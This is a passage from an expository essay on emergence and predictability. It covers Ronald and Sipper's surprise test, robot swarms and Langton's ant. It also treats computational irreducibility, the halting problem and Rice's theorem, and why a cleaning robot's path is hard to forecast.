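Ronald and colleagues' verdict on the simulated birds fits this standard less well. They say flocking stopped being surprising because computer graphics artists had used the technique so widely. But an animator may have produced many flocks without being able to explain why they reunite after passing an obstacle. If the test is how hard it is to connect the rules with the behaviour, wide use matters only if it has taught people how the connection works. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* calls the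 surprise condition "highly controversial", mainly because people define surprise in different ways, and Ronald and colleagues seem to use more than one meaning.

The researcher Peter Cariani had described emergence as the deviation of a system's behaviour from an observer's model of it, and they write that anyone who accepts that view would want to document her expectations before diagnosing emergence. This would be a useful safeguard against hindsight, although they offer no such records for their own four cases.

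### Three grades of surprise

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) applied the test to engineering and distinguished three grades of surprise. They drew on the distinction made by Henry Bauer, a writer on science, between the known, the known unknown and the unknown unknown. Two imaginary jobs for the same engineer illustrate the lower grades.

In one example, a company hires the engineer to automate mail delivery in an office building with carts that follow lines of fluorescent dye on the floor. The client gives the requirements in the observation language: each cart should visit certain areas at least once per round, avoid getting stuck and leave people room to pass. The engineer translates them into the design language, here a layout of lines. Using geometry and experience with such carts, the engineer can predict how they will behave on any layout. Ronald and Sipper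 call this result "unsurprise", and they think conventional engineers should always aim for it.

The company's president is so pleased that he orders what he takes to be a similar machine, a robot that will clear paper scraps and drink cans from the research department's floors at night. This time the engineer evolves the controller. In tests the robot cleans up 72 per cent of the items it finds, and the president is ready to pay. The engineer watches the robot's strange trajectories with fascination but cannot fully explain how its sensors, motors and control algorithms produce that performance. Nobody can offer more than partial descriptions and educated guesses. To make the robot work in different surroundings, the engineer would have to evolve it again there.

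An engineer can fully expect a robot to work and still be amazed that it does. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning your own surprise party. The phrase makes sense because the engineer can predict the robot's score without being able to explain it. Suppose the robot finds 100 items a night and has an independent 72 per cent chance of cleaning up each one. On at least nineteen nights in twenty, it will collect between 63 and 81 items. An engineer who predicts a total in that range will rarely be wrong, even with no idea why the robot approaches a can from the left.

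This distinction also helps answer an objection from software engineering. In *Emergence and Software development Based on a Survey of Emergence Definitions*, Deguet, Magnin and Demazeau (2007) argue that in conventional development, a designer must be able to predict a program's behaviour from its code, so behaviour that passes the emergence test can hardly meet that requirement. The engineer could not have derived the 72 per cent from the controller, but once the robot exists, trials can make its score predictable even if the mechanism is still poorly understood. Deguet and colleagues themselves suggest building such systems by repeated adjustment or machine learning, without first understanding how they will work.

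The remaining grade, "surprising surprise", leaves the observer totally taken aback. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, published a year earlier, Ronald and Sipper imagine a neural network that recognises troublemakers' faces at the entrance to a city hall. It scores 98.5 per cent in the laboratory and 2.3 per cent on its first day in use. The engineer traces the failure to different lighting, an explanation in the observation language. Nobody can say what went wrong among the network's neurons and weights, so the only remedy is to retrain it on site. Surprises of this grade are almost always nasty in engineering, which is one reason Ronald and Sipper want stricter testing for products that pass the emergence test. In artificial life they can be the goal, since an entirely new form of life would astonish everyone.

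The three grades combine two separate matters in what looks like one scale: whether the outcome falls within the range the engineer expected, and whether the engineer can explain it. For example, a caretaker might roll out a rug over the mail cart's line. The cart would stop, and the engineer would immediately understand why. That outcome is unexpected but easy to explain, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the three grades.

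### Six robots in a circle

Ronald and colleagues make the judgement of emergence depend on how sophisticated the observer is, but they say little about what the observer has to see and know. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, try to specify this. They begin with three examples: more than 75,000 rubber ducks racing down the river in Chicago, drones forming the image of a bird in a light show, and a flock of starlings. Most people agree that the starlings are a swarm and the ducks are not, but they disagree about the drones. Engineers tend to call the drones a swarm because they coordinate successfully, while biologists and psychologists tend to object because of how they do it.

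Vega and Nowzari separate what an outsider can measure, chiefly the agents' positions over time, from what is usually hidden, such as their sensors, memory and control rules. Positions are enough to identify a group behaviour. In their running example, six agents are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, and all of them move along it at a speed of 1. A lap takes 2π seconds, or about 6.3. The agents are "milling" if their average speed is above zero and a quantity called circliness equals zero:

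circliness = (largest distance from the centre − smallest distance) / smallest distance

Every agent is exactly 1 from the centre, so the circliness is (1 − 1)/1 = 0 and the group is milling. Anyone with the same measurements and definitions must agree. But the measurements are not enough to determine whether the milling is emergent, because at least four mechanisms could produce it.

| What produces the circle | Type of emergence | Swarm? |
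|---|---|---|
| The six are parts of one rigid object, like ducks on a merry-go-round | None | No |
| Outside forces carry six separate objects around | Nominal | No |
| Each robot turns one way if it sees another robot ahead, and the other way if it doesn't | Weak | Yes |
| Each robot steers to circle a chosen centre and keep its distance from its neighbours | Weak | No |

In this scheme, emergence is nominal when each agent moves independently of the others and weak when the agents respond to one another. The robots that steer around a chosen centre respond to one another, but Vega and Nowzari do not consider them a swarm because they have instructions for forming the circle. These robots would also fail Ronald and colleagues' test, because the design language already contains the pattern.

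An observer can sometimes narrow the possibilities by looking more closely, which might reveal rods joining the six agents, or by taking a wider view, which might reveal the rest of the merry-go-round. Vega and Nowzari also say that a single object cannot show emergence, so the cleaning robot's circling is emergent only if the table leg counts as part of the system.

Other researchers had argued that emergence depends only on this sort of resolution and scope. Vega and Nowzari add the observer's knowledge of the system's inner workings, and conclude that two people watching the same system at the same moment can disagree about whether it shows emergence. They also propose, without a formal proof, that any behaviour produced by one type of emergence could be produced in another system by the type below it. If so, a video of moving robots is not enough to identify the type of emergence behind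 their behaviour.

The argument shows that people need to know about the mechanism before they can classify a behaviour, but not that the classification is "ultimately subjective", as Vega and Nowzari put it. Their own definitions depend on whether the agents respond to one another, which is a fact about the agents. An observer who takes six reactive robots for a merry-go-round has made a mistake that an experiment could expose. If someone lifted one robot out of the circle, objects carried by outside forces would keep moving as before. Robots designed to space themselves evenly would probably spread out from 60 degrees apart to 72. In the reactive group, a robot that had been turning because it saw the missing one would start turning the other way. Vega and Nowzari make the same general point when they say that systems which look alike in controlled conditions can behave very differently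 when disturbed.

### When the surprise goes and the pattern stays

In *On Complexity and Emergence*, the computer scientist Russell Standish objects to the surprise condition because a pattern is still there after people learn to recognise it and stop being surprised. He uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. One small arrangement of cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. It moves the same way whether the observer is astonished at seeing one for the first time or bored after seeing thousands.

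Standish calls a phenomenon emergent if the observation language has a basic concept for it that the design language cannot express. The rules of the Game of Life are written in terms of cells, states and neighbourhoods. Someone could list the cells that make up a glider at one moment, but the list would not cover gliders elsewhere on the grid or in the other three orientations. It also would not show that a glider here and another one cell further along the diagonal can be the same glider at different times. Standish adds that the description containing the new concept must be a good theory of the system, so inventing a word is not enough to create emergence.

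This definition still depends on a choice of languages, but Standish thinks it can be objective. He compares it with entropy in physics. Boltzmann's formula is

*S* = *k* ln *W*

where *k* is a constant and *W* is the number of detailed arrangements that fit a given large-scale description. Suppose ten cleaning robots, five red and five blue, work in a two-storey building. If we record only that five robots are upstairs, 252 arrangements fit. If we also record that three of those five are red, only 100 do. The answer depends on the description, but everyone who uses the same description gets the same answer, whatever they expected.

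Standish's definition also has a weak point, because it requires that an emergent concept not be a "simple compound" of design concepts, and people can disagree about what is simple. He acknowledges that the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen would have seen gliders as merely complicated combinations of simple machines. Cooper (2015), in *The Machine as Data*, tries to make the idea more precise. He credits Ronald and colleagues with seeing the need for two languages, but regrets that they "fell back on the old criterion of 'surprise'". He would instead consider whether a system's basic relations are enough to define the pattern, and how complex the definition must be. He concedes that we may struggle to find one in practice.

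Systems engineers have a more practical complaint. In *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, Ferris describes a builder who assembles some components and finds an unexpected property. If emergence means unexpectedness, the property is emergent in this system but not in an identical one built later, because the builder should now expect it. Ferris calls this a "creeping boundary". He wants the classification to stay the same as knowledge grows, so he defines emergent characteristics as those that arise from assembling a system's elements and that no element shows when viewed alone. *Emergent Properties*, a page in a researcher's online notebook, similarly objects that definitions based on foresight make emergence "an accidental result of what we happened to notice first".

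The same dispute has reached research on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Later work found that some of these jumps become gradual improvements under a more continuous measure, although other researchers question how general that result is. For example, if an answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently, those scores correspond to 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit. Someone tracking single digits would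 then have been less surprised by the largest model than someone tracking whole answers.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence means something more rigorous than behaviour that a human observer didn't expect. At a minimum, it requires a shorter description of the system that omits small-scale detail but still predicts what happens. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure without tracking each molecule. Similarly, anyone who knows that the robot is circling the table leg and takes a minute per lap can predict that it will be on the far side in thirty seconds, without knowing anything about its sensors.

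Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, had already shown how to keep an observer in such a definition without requiring surprise. As Deguet and colleagues explain it, the observer is a set of detectors and tools for describing what they detect. Emergence occurs when another detector becomes active and the system becomes simpler to describe. A "circling" detector would simplify the description because one word and a few numbers could replace a long list of positions.

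### What each side gets right

A definition of emergence that leaves out surprise may cover almost everything. By Ferris's definition, a table's ability to stand is emergent, because no single leg has it. He accepts this breadth, since the purpose of engineering is to produce effects that the separate parts lack. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the same breadth as a reason to distrust the word "emergence". *Is Emergence Magic?*, an essay that defends the concept against him, reports that when someone asked him whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism were emergent, he said they were, and so were non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. Krakauer and colleagues see a related difficulty with engineered systems, which all need large-scale behaviour that does not depend on every microscopic detail. People rarely call that behaviour emergent, because someone designed or trained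 the system to produce it.

The surprise condition does narrow what counts as emergent by separating the rubbish-collecting robot from the mail cart, a distinction that matters to whoever has to repair them. Its defenders can also partly answer the objection that their verdicts change. Standish himself grants that Ronald and colleagues offered only a test, not a definition. More than a decade later, Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, restated the three conditions unchanged and accepted the label "epistemological" for them, meaning that they concern what observers know. Vega and Nowzari agree that it makes no sense for a classification to change as knowledge grows, and would tie each verdict to a stated body of knowledge. For example, the statement "flocking surprised researchers who knew the three rules in 1987" does not become false when later researchers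 are not surprised.

This reply works, but it makes emergence a relation between a system and a person, so "is this behaviour emergent?" has no answer until someone says for whom. Ferris needs a term that applies to a system whoever is looking at it. The vocabulary-based definitions come closer to providing one, and they match how most people talk about flocks and gliders. Another proposal is to call behaviour emergent when simulation is the best way to predict it, which also doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

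It therefore seems better to use "emergent" for the pattern and to say separately who can explain it. The circling and the rubbish robot's pursuit of cans are both emergent, though the programmer can explain the circling and the rubbish robot's designer can't explain the pursuit. If a colleague worked out how the controller finds the cans, the pursuit would still be just as emergent, but the engineer might then be able to say whether the robot would work in a different office without having to evolve it again.

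## Behaviour that can be found only by running the program

So far, each observer of the cleaning robot has lacked some information. The passer-by had not read its rules, and the programmer did not know where the crumbs had fallen. Suppose instead that a programmer knows every line of a program and the exact starting state of everything it acts on, and that nothing from outside interferes. Everything that happens will then follow from what she knows, but she may still have to go through the same steps as the program to work it out.

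### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A century later the British physicist Douglas Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain" for computers. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), he told readers of the *Times* in 1946 that these machines do only what their operators instruct them to do, and in 1949 he quoted Lovelace in support.

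Turing (1950) discussed what he considered a better variant of Lady Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". For example, he might assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment. He expected a critic to answer that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and were no credit to the machine.

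*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) calls this reply "a bit quick", partly because the word "surprise" is ambiguous. The reply also misses what Lovelace said. She denied that the engine originates anything, but she did not claim that the people giving it orders know the result in advance. In another note, she pointed out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has yet worked out, as long as someone knows which operations to carry out. She thought much of the engine's value might lie in this. She could therefore have accepted all of Turing's surprises without changing her mind. Turing's example is also weak evidence about machines, because a more careful person would have checked the voltages.

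Turing makes a better point at the end of his reply. He traces the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Surprisal rests on the same assumption. Turing's point does answer the popular version of Lovelace's remark, that a programmer must know what a program will do because she wrote it. The program can follow her instructions exactly and still surprise her, because she may have little idea of their consequences.

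The same paper describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict its answer to a new number from its earlier replies alone. Someone who had the program could work out any answer on paper, though more slowly than the computer.

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a test based on Lovelace's objection. A machine passes if it can repeatably produce some output and its designer cannot explain how. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) reports the criticism that no machine could pass, because anyone able to build it could explain the output given enough time. A designer can explain a deterministic program's output by tracing it step by step, but if the trace is as long as the run itself, it gives the result no sooner than running the program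 would.

### Weak emergence and computational irreducibility

The philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition of emergence on this difficulty in 1997. He called a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but people can derive it only by simulation. (Vega and Nowzari's "weak" emergence requires only that the agents respond to one another.) The word "weak" distinguishes Bedau's idea from strong emergence, in which a whole has powers that do not follow from its parts.

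Many step-by-step processes can be predicted without a simulation. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives examples from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change colour according to the colours of nearby cells. The simplest kind is a single row of cells, and each new row depends on the one before. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the starting row has a single black cell, the 1,024th row after it has exactly two, 1,024 places to the left and right of the original. We can work this out without drawing the rows in between, because the black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. Rule 30 is just as short, but from the same start it produces a pattern that looks random, and there seems to be no direct way to calculate a distant row.

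The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s for processes of this second sort. Informally, a process is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome is much shorter than running it. In Wolfram's original version, the only way to reach step *n* is through all the previous steps. Zwirn points out that this condition is too easy to break, because a series of slightly different steps could also reach step *n* and would count as a shortcut even though it saved no work.

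His formal definition, which he developed with Jean-Paul Delahaye, allows for this. Let *f*(*n*) be the state of the process after *n* steps. An enumerating machine calculates *f*(*n*) by writing out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order, and *T*(*n*) is the time the fastest such machine needs. An approximation to this machine writes out other results, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, which are so close to the real ones that recovering each *f*(*i*) from *r*ᵢ takes a time of order

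*T*(*n*) / *n*

or roughly the average cost of one step. The function *f* is computationally irreducible if every machine that calculates it must pass through such an approximation. It follows that no machine can calculate *f*(*n*) faster than the fastest enumerating machine.

This definition makes the idea precise but hard to apply. Zwirn says that proving any particular function meets the definition is out of reach, and he offers rule 110, Langton's ant and several others only as candidates.

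### Ten thousand steps of Langton's ant

Langton's ant moves one cell at a time on a grid. It turns right on white cells and left on black ones, and changes the colour of each cell as it leaves. Suppose it starts on a white grid, facing north. The first four cells are white, so it turns right four times, paints a two-by-two black square and returns to its starting cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left, paints it white and leaves to the west. It then crosses three more white cells, turning right and painting each one black, and returns to the starting cell again. After these eight steps there are six black cells, in a pattern that looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees.

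The ant repeatedly forms symmetrical shapes for about 500 steps. It then wanders with no apparent order until around step 10,000, when it starts repeating the same 104 moves, which build its highway along a diagonal.

The ant's path is easy to predict once the highway begins. *Ants on the highway* (2024) explains that after every 104 steps the ant is two rows and two columns further along, with the same pattern of cells around it. Because the rules are fixed and the grid ahead is blank, the ant must repeat the same 104 moves for ever. Its position at step 1,000,000 can therefore be found by dividing the remaining 990,000 steps by 104 instead of running them. The ant will have completed about 9,500 cycles and will be about 19,000 rows and 19,000 columns from where the highway started.

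On a blank grid, the first 10,000 or so steps, together with the argument that the cycle must repeat, prove that the ant builds its highway. Zwirn writes that no one can prove the ant will build its highway and that this remains an observation, which is too strong for this case. Nobody has proved the highway conjecture, the general claim that the ant ends up on a highway from every starting pattern with a finite number of black cells.

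All simulations support the conjecture. *Ants on the highway* reports irregular phases of mostly 1,000 to 100,000 steps for simple starting patterns, and no run that suggests an exception. But there are infinitely many finite patterns, so no number of runs can prove it. Etse wrote in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (June 2026) that the conjecture had "never been formally established", and nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

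### What mathematicians can prove without running the ant

Mathematicians do know some things about every starting pattern. In 1992 Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved that the ant always leaves any finite region, however the cells are coloured. The argument is short:

1. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. On a chessboard colouring of the grid, it therefore enters all the squares of one colour horizontally and all the others vertically.
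2. Suppose the ant stayed in a finite region for ever. It would visit some cells infinitely often, and after a certain time it would visit only those. Take the cell furthest to the right among them, or the highest of these if there are several. The cells above it and to its right are not in the set.
3. If the ant enters this corner cell horizontally, it must come from the left, and it can leave only upwards or downwards. The cell changes colour at each visit, so the ant leaves downwards on one visit and upwards on the next. The upward move takes it out of the set, which is a contradiction.
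4. If it enters vertically, it must come from below, and every other visit sends it out to the right, which is a contradiction too.

The proof covers infinitely many starting patterns and needs no simulation. It doesn't show where the ant will go after it leaves, or whether it will build a highway.

Etse has added limits on how long the ant can stay in a region. The same arrangement of colours can never occur twice while the ant is inside, so it must leave a region of *d* cells within 2^*d* steps. For a rectangle two cells high and *n* cells long, the maximum is exactly 6(*n* − 1) steps. If the rectangle is ten cells long, this lowers the limit from 1,048,576 steps to 54.

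Other results suggest that no shortcut is likely to answer every question about the ant. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arranged coloured cells so that the ant's path carries out logical operations. The ant enters a "gate" from the left and visits an input cell, whose colour determines which of two paths it takes. On one path, the ant passes through an output cell and changes its colour. On the other, it avoids that cell. Both paths leave the gate on the right. By joining such gates, they could make the ant evaluate any logic circuit.

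The question "will the ant ever visit this cell?" is therefore P-hard. This means that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time is easy to translate into a question of this kind. Polynomial time is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If many processors working together could answer questions about the ant dramatically faster than one processor could, they could do the same for all those problems. Most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible, so P-hardness is some evidence that the ant has no general shortcut, but it does not prove computational irreducibility.

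### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Gajardo and colleagues also showed that, on an infinite starting pattern, the ant can imitate any computer. Some questions about it are then undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will ever stop. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can answer it for all programs and all inputs. The proof uses a program designed to do the opposite of what anyone predicts:

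1. Suppose someone has written a checker. Given any program and any input, it always reports correctly whether the program will stop on that input or run for ever.
2. Use the checker to write another program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program *P*, Contrary runs the checker to find out what *P* does when its input is its own text. If the report is "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the report is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
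3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker reports that Contrary stops, it runs for ever, and if the checker reports that it runs for ever, it stops. The report is wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this finding to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as the number of lines.

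To see how the proof works, suppose a checker could determine whether any given robot controller will ever order full speed. For any program *P* and any input, we could write a controller that keeps the wheels still while it runs *P* on that input in memory, and orders full speed if and only if *P* stops. The checker could then determine whether *P* stops, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof for another property replaces full speed with a behaviour that has that property. If a robot that sits still for ever already has the property, the proof uses a behaviour that lacks it instead.

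*What Makes a Computation Unconventional?* (Cooper, 2013) connects the halting problem with the difficulty of checking software, which in practice tends to proceed by experiment and repeated bug fixes. The connection is real but easy to exaggerate.

### What these theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable. Suppose the last line of a controller reduces every speed command above 0.3 metres per second to 0.3, and no other line can send commands to the motors. Anyone who reads that line can prove that the robot will never order a higher speed. They don't need to understand the rest of the program, even if it is a million lines long and often behaves unexpectedly. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that could settle the same question for every possible controller.

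Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easier to analyse. A program will certainly stop if it never calls itself and the number of times each loop runs is fixed before that loop begins. A checker can also be useful without covering every program, if it answers "safe" only when it has found a proof and "don't know" otherwise. An engineer who gets "don't know" can simplify the controller and try again. Contrary is a problem for a checker that must give a definite answer every time, but engineers don't have to use Contrary in a robot.

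The halting proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with *b* bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, has at most 2^*b* possible states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2^*b* steps, it must have repeated a state and will run for ever. We can therefore decide in principle whether it stops. With one kilobyte of memory there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, far too many to go through one by one, so the obstacle for such a machine is the amount of work rather than undecidability.

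Whether a robot will *ever* order full speed is undecidable, but we can work out whether it will do so in the next hour if we know its starting state and everything that will reach its sensors. A Roomba goes through at most about 240,000 cycles of sensing and acting in an hour, so we can run through those cycles and check whether any of them orders full speed.

The ant's undecidable questions have a similar limit, because they depend on infinite starting patterns. Gajardo and colleagues note that if the highway conjecture is true, every question about a finite pattern is decidable. We could run the ant until the highway appeared and work out the rest. *Definability in the Real Universe* describes how hard it is to find natural examples of incomputability. Researchers can recognise a case if they built it to be incomputable, or if they can show that solving it would solve a problem already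 known to be incomputable, such as the halting problem. Someone who says that the halting problem makes a certain robot unpredictable therefore needs to show how the robot's behaviour encodes such a problem, not just that the robot contains a computer.

### Is this kind of unpredictability independent of the observer?

Zwirn's main claim is that computational irreducibility gives an objective account of emergence, which needs no observer at all. His argument is roughly this:

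1. Some processes follow simple, deterministic rules, but no algorithm can reach a later state without calculating the earlier states or close approximations to them.
2. Whether such an algorithm exists is a mathematical fact, and it does not depend on what anyone knows or expects.
3. The lack of such an algorithm is the essence of emergence.

The second premise seems right however fast the computer is. Someone who works through the ant's moves on paper at five seconds a step needs about fourteen hours to reach the highway. A laptop goes through the same steps in a fraction of a second. Its speed affects who can make the prediction in time, but has no effect on whether a shortcut exists.

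Zwirn accepts that surprise depends on how fast the observer can calculate. The ant would probably not surprise beings who could run thousands of steps in their heads, although they would still be unable to do longer calculations. He therefore calls his full explanation a hybrid, with irreducibility as its objective part and our inability to foresee the result as its subjective part. This is a weaker position than the view that emergence needs no observer, but it is easier to defend.

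A better theory poses a greater problem for claims of irreducibility than a faster computer does. If someone found a formula for rule 30, it would show that the rows had never been irreducible. Irreducibility is an objective property, but any judgement that a system has it remains provisional until someone proves it. Cooper quotes the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asks whether a robot's behaviour surprises its designer because of a shortcoming in the analysis "or because of something else". Without a proof of irreducibility, we cannot rule out a shortcoming in the analysis.

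Zwirn lists the ant as a candidate for irreducibility, but on the blank grid it does not meet his definition, which concerns how the work grows as *n* increases. After the first 10,000 or so steps, a short calculation gives the ant's position at any later step. A computer could store the irregular part in a table and use division for the rest. The ant could be irreducible only in some broader sense that covers many starting patterns.

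The third premise also looks doubtful. A glider in the Game of Life moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 400 steps it will be 100 cells away if nothing blocks it. Its movement is easy to predict, yet the glider is a standard example of emergence. The cleaning robot's circling is also emergent and easy to predict once it has begun. Irreducibility would explain why some behaviour is hard to predict even with complete knowledge, but it does not seem to be what makes a pattern emergent.

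Bedau's definition fits the highway better, since everyone who knows that it starts around step 10,000 on a blank grid has relied on a simulation. But "only by simulation" can mean either that no other method exists, which no one has proved for the ant, or that nobody has found one, which describes what mathematicians know in 2026 rather than the ant itself.

### What a simulation gives the programmer

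A behaviour can be computationally irreducible and still be predictable in practice. A programmer with complete knowledge and a fast computer can predict it without a shortcut, by running a simulation that finishes before the robot does. This is possible because robots are slow compared with computers. At the Roomba's rate, three hours of cleaning is about 720,000 cycles. If the computer takes ten microseconds to simulate each cycle, including the movement of the wheels, it will finish in about seven seconds. The programmer can find out where the robot will be at ten past three before it has left its dock.

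She would have less of an advantage over a program that only calculates and already runs on the fastest machine available. Her copy would finish no sooner than the original, so if there were no shortcut to the result, she would learn it when everyone else did.

She can also use the simulation to answer questions she didn't think of beforehand. She may not have suspected that the robot would circle the table leg, but she will see it in the recorded path. She can then move the crumbs or change the turning angle and rerun the afternoon to see whether the circling stops. A thousand simulated afternoons would take about two hours.

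Each run covers only one starting state, however, and a thousand runs without a collision do not prove that the next will also be free of one. Sometimes she can prove more by looking for a repetition. If the complete state of the robot and the kitchen occurs twice, and nothing interferes, everything between the two occurrences must repeat forever, so the simulation proves what will happen at all later times. In a real kitchen the brush wears down and the crumbs move, so an exact repetition is unlikely. Her seven-second forecast also depends on starting with the correct position of every crumb and the correct slip of each wheel.

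## Predicting a robot in a particular time and place

Even if the programmer knew where every crumb lay at the start, her simulation would leave out anything that happened in the kitchen while the robot was working. She can therefore understand the program completely and still not know where the robot will go.

### The missing term

With the time steps written in, the equation for the robot's surroundings is

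*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

The programmer can calculate the motor command *a*ₜ from her own rule. She has a fair approximation of the physics, *f*, and an estimate of the room's starting state, *x*₀. She doesn't know *w*ₜ, the outside influences during step *t*, such as draughts, cats and dropped spoons, and she can't work it out from the program.

One missing value might do little harm, but each new state goes back into the equation:

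*x*₂ = *f*(*f*(*x*₀, *a*₀, *w*₀), *a*₁, *w*₁)

Forecasting step *n* therefore requires knowing every earlier disturbance, or about 240,000 of them for an hour of a Roomba's cleaning. The disturbances also change what the sensors detect, so the programmer soon cannot predict the motor commands either, even though she wrote the rule for them. Computational irreducibility is a separate problem, because even with a shortcut through the calculation, she would not know when the cat will come in.

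Some of what she doesn't know concerns the robot's own parts. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) point out that the strength of an infrared reflection is only a rough measure of distance. A black table leg usually reflects less than a white one, so the robot may respond to them at different distances. Wheels slip more on wet tiles than on dry ones. Contact is especially hard to predict, because a slight difference in where the robot hits a chair leg may change whether it turns left or right.

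The layout of the room also varies from home to home and from hour to hour. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes homes as cluttered and unpredictable, and reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to cope with them. A second robot in the same room makes prediction harder, because it runs a program that the first robot's programmer may never have seen, and each machine moves things into the other's path.

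People are even harder to account for because they adapt to the robot. Discover Magazine's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals* warns Roomba buyers to be prepared to adjust their floor plan so that the robot doesn't get stuck. Telling people a forecast can even make it wrong. If the programmer tells the owner that the robot will jam under the sofa at three o'clock, the owner will probably block the gap and prevent the jam.

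### How fast a small error grows

Suppose the programmer measures the robot's starting position to within 1 millimetre, and the error in her forecast doubles every second. After *n* seconds the error is 2ⁿ millimetres. After ten seconds it is 1,024 millimetres, just over a metre, which is enough for the forecast to place the robot on the wrong side of a table leg.

If she measured the starting position a thousand times more precisely, she could predict only ten seconds further ahead. To predict the position one minute ahead to within a metre, she would have to know the starting position to within about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

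The doubling time is invented, and real errors grow at different rates depending on what the robot is doing. A robot that crosses an open floor with its heading off by one degree drifts about 17 millimetres sideways for every metre it travels, so the error grows steadily instead of doubling. Bouncing off round objects tends to multiply errors.

Some interactions between a robot and its surroundings shrink small errors. A robot that follows a wall at a fixed distance keeps correcting itself, so a small error in its starting distance soon disappears. Pfeifer and Bongard describe a similar effect in Puppy, a four-legged robot that the engineer Fumiya Iida built in Zurich. Its program only swings the shoulder and hip joints back and forth. When someone puts Puppy on the ground, it scrabbles at the floor for a few swings and then settles into a fairly smooth run. The run results from the swinging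 combined with Puppy's shape, the springs in its legs, friction and gravity. An observer can expect the run without knowing how each foot first touched the floor, but predicting where Puppy will be a minute later is harder.

### A billion kitchens

The programmer could try to prepare for every situation the robot might meet, instead of forecasting one afternoon. Suppose she describes a home by thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is wet, whether a chair is pulled out and whether there is a dog. These features can combine in 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, ways. At seven seconds for each simulated afternoon, one computer would need about 240 years to simulate them all. A thousand computers could finish in about three months, but with ten more features they would also need about 240 years.

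Many of the combinations make no difference to the robot, so the task is in one respect easier than it looks. The robot's two rules work the same way whether or not the radio is on. Some failures also occur when just two features coincide, such as a wet floor and a dog. There are 1,740 ways to choose two of the thirty features and fix a value for each, and eight well-chosen kitchens can include them all.

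But somebody has to write the list of features, and any feature they don't think of will be missing from every test. Few people would think to list whether an obstacle is narrower than the gap between the robot's sensors, yet in an experiment in Zurich that feature completely changed how the robots behaved.

### Obstacle avoiders that heaped up cubes

In the 1990s the ethologist René te Boekhorst and the engineer Marinus Maris built a group of small robots at the University of Zurich. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, call them Didabots, short for "didactical robots". Each had two motors and two infrared sensors, one at the front left and one at the front right. When the sensor on one side responded, a very simple neural network turned the robot towards the other side, which was intended to avoid obstacles. If neither sensor responded, the robot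 drove straight ahead.

Maris and te Boekhorst let the robots loose in an arena with foam cubes scattered at random. After about 20 minutes, most of the cubes were in a few heaps and others lay along the walls. Nothing in the robots' program represented cubes, pushing or heaps. The heaps formed because of where the sensors were:

1. The sensors were further apart than the width of a cube, and each could detect objects only within a limited angle. A cube straight ahead fell between them, so neither responded.
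2. The robot therefore kept going and pushed the cube in front of it.
3. When another cube came close on one side, the sensor on that side responded. The robot turned away and left the first cube next to the second.
4. Two cubes together made it more likely that a robot would leave a third one there, so the heap tended to grow.

When the sensors are closer to the front of the robot, it detects a cube straight ahead and turns away, so no heaps form. The program and the arena are the same in both cases, but the rule π receives different sensor readings.

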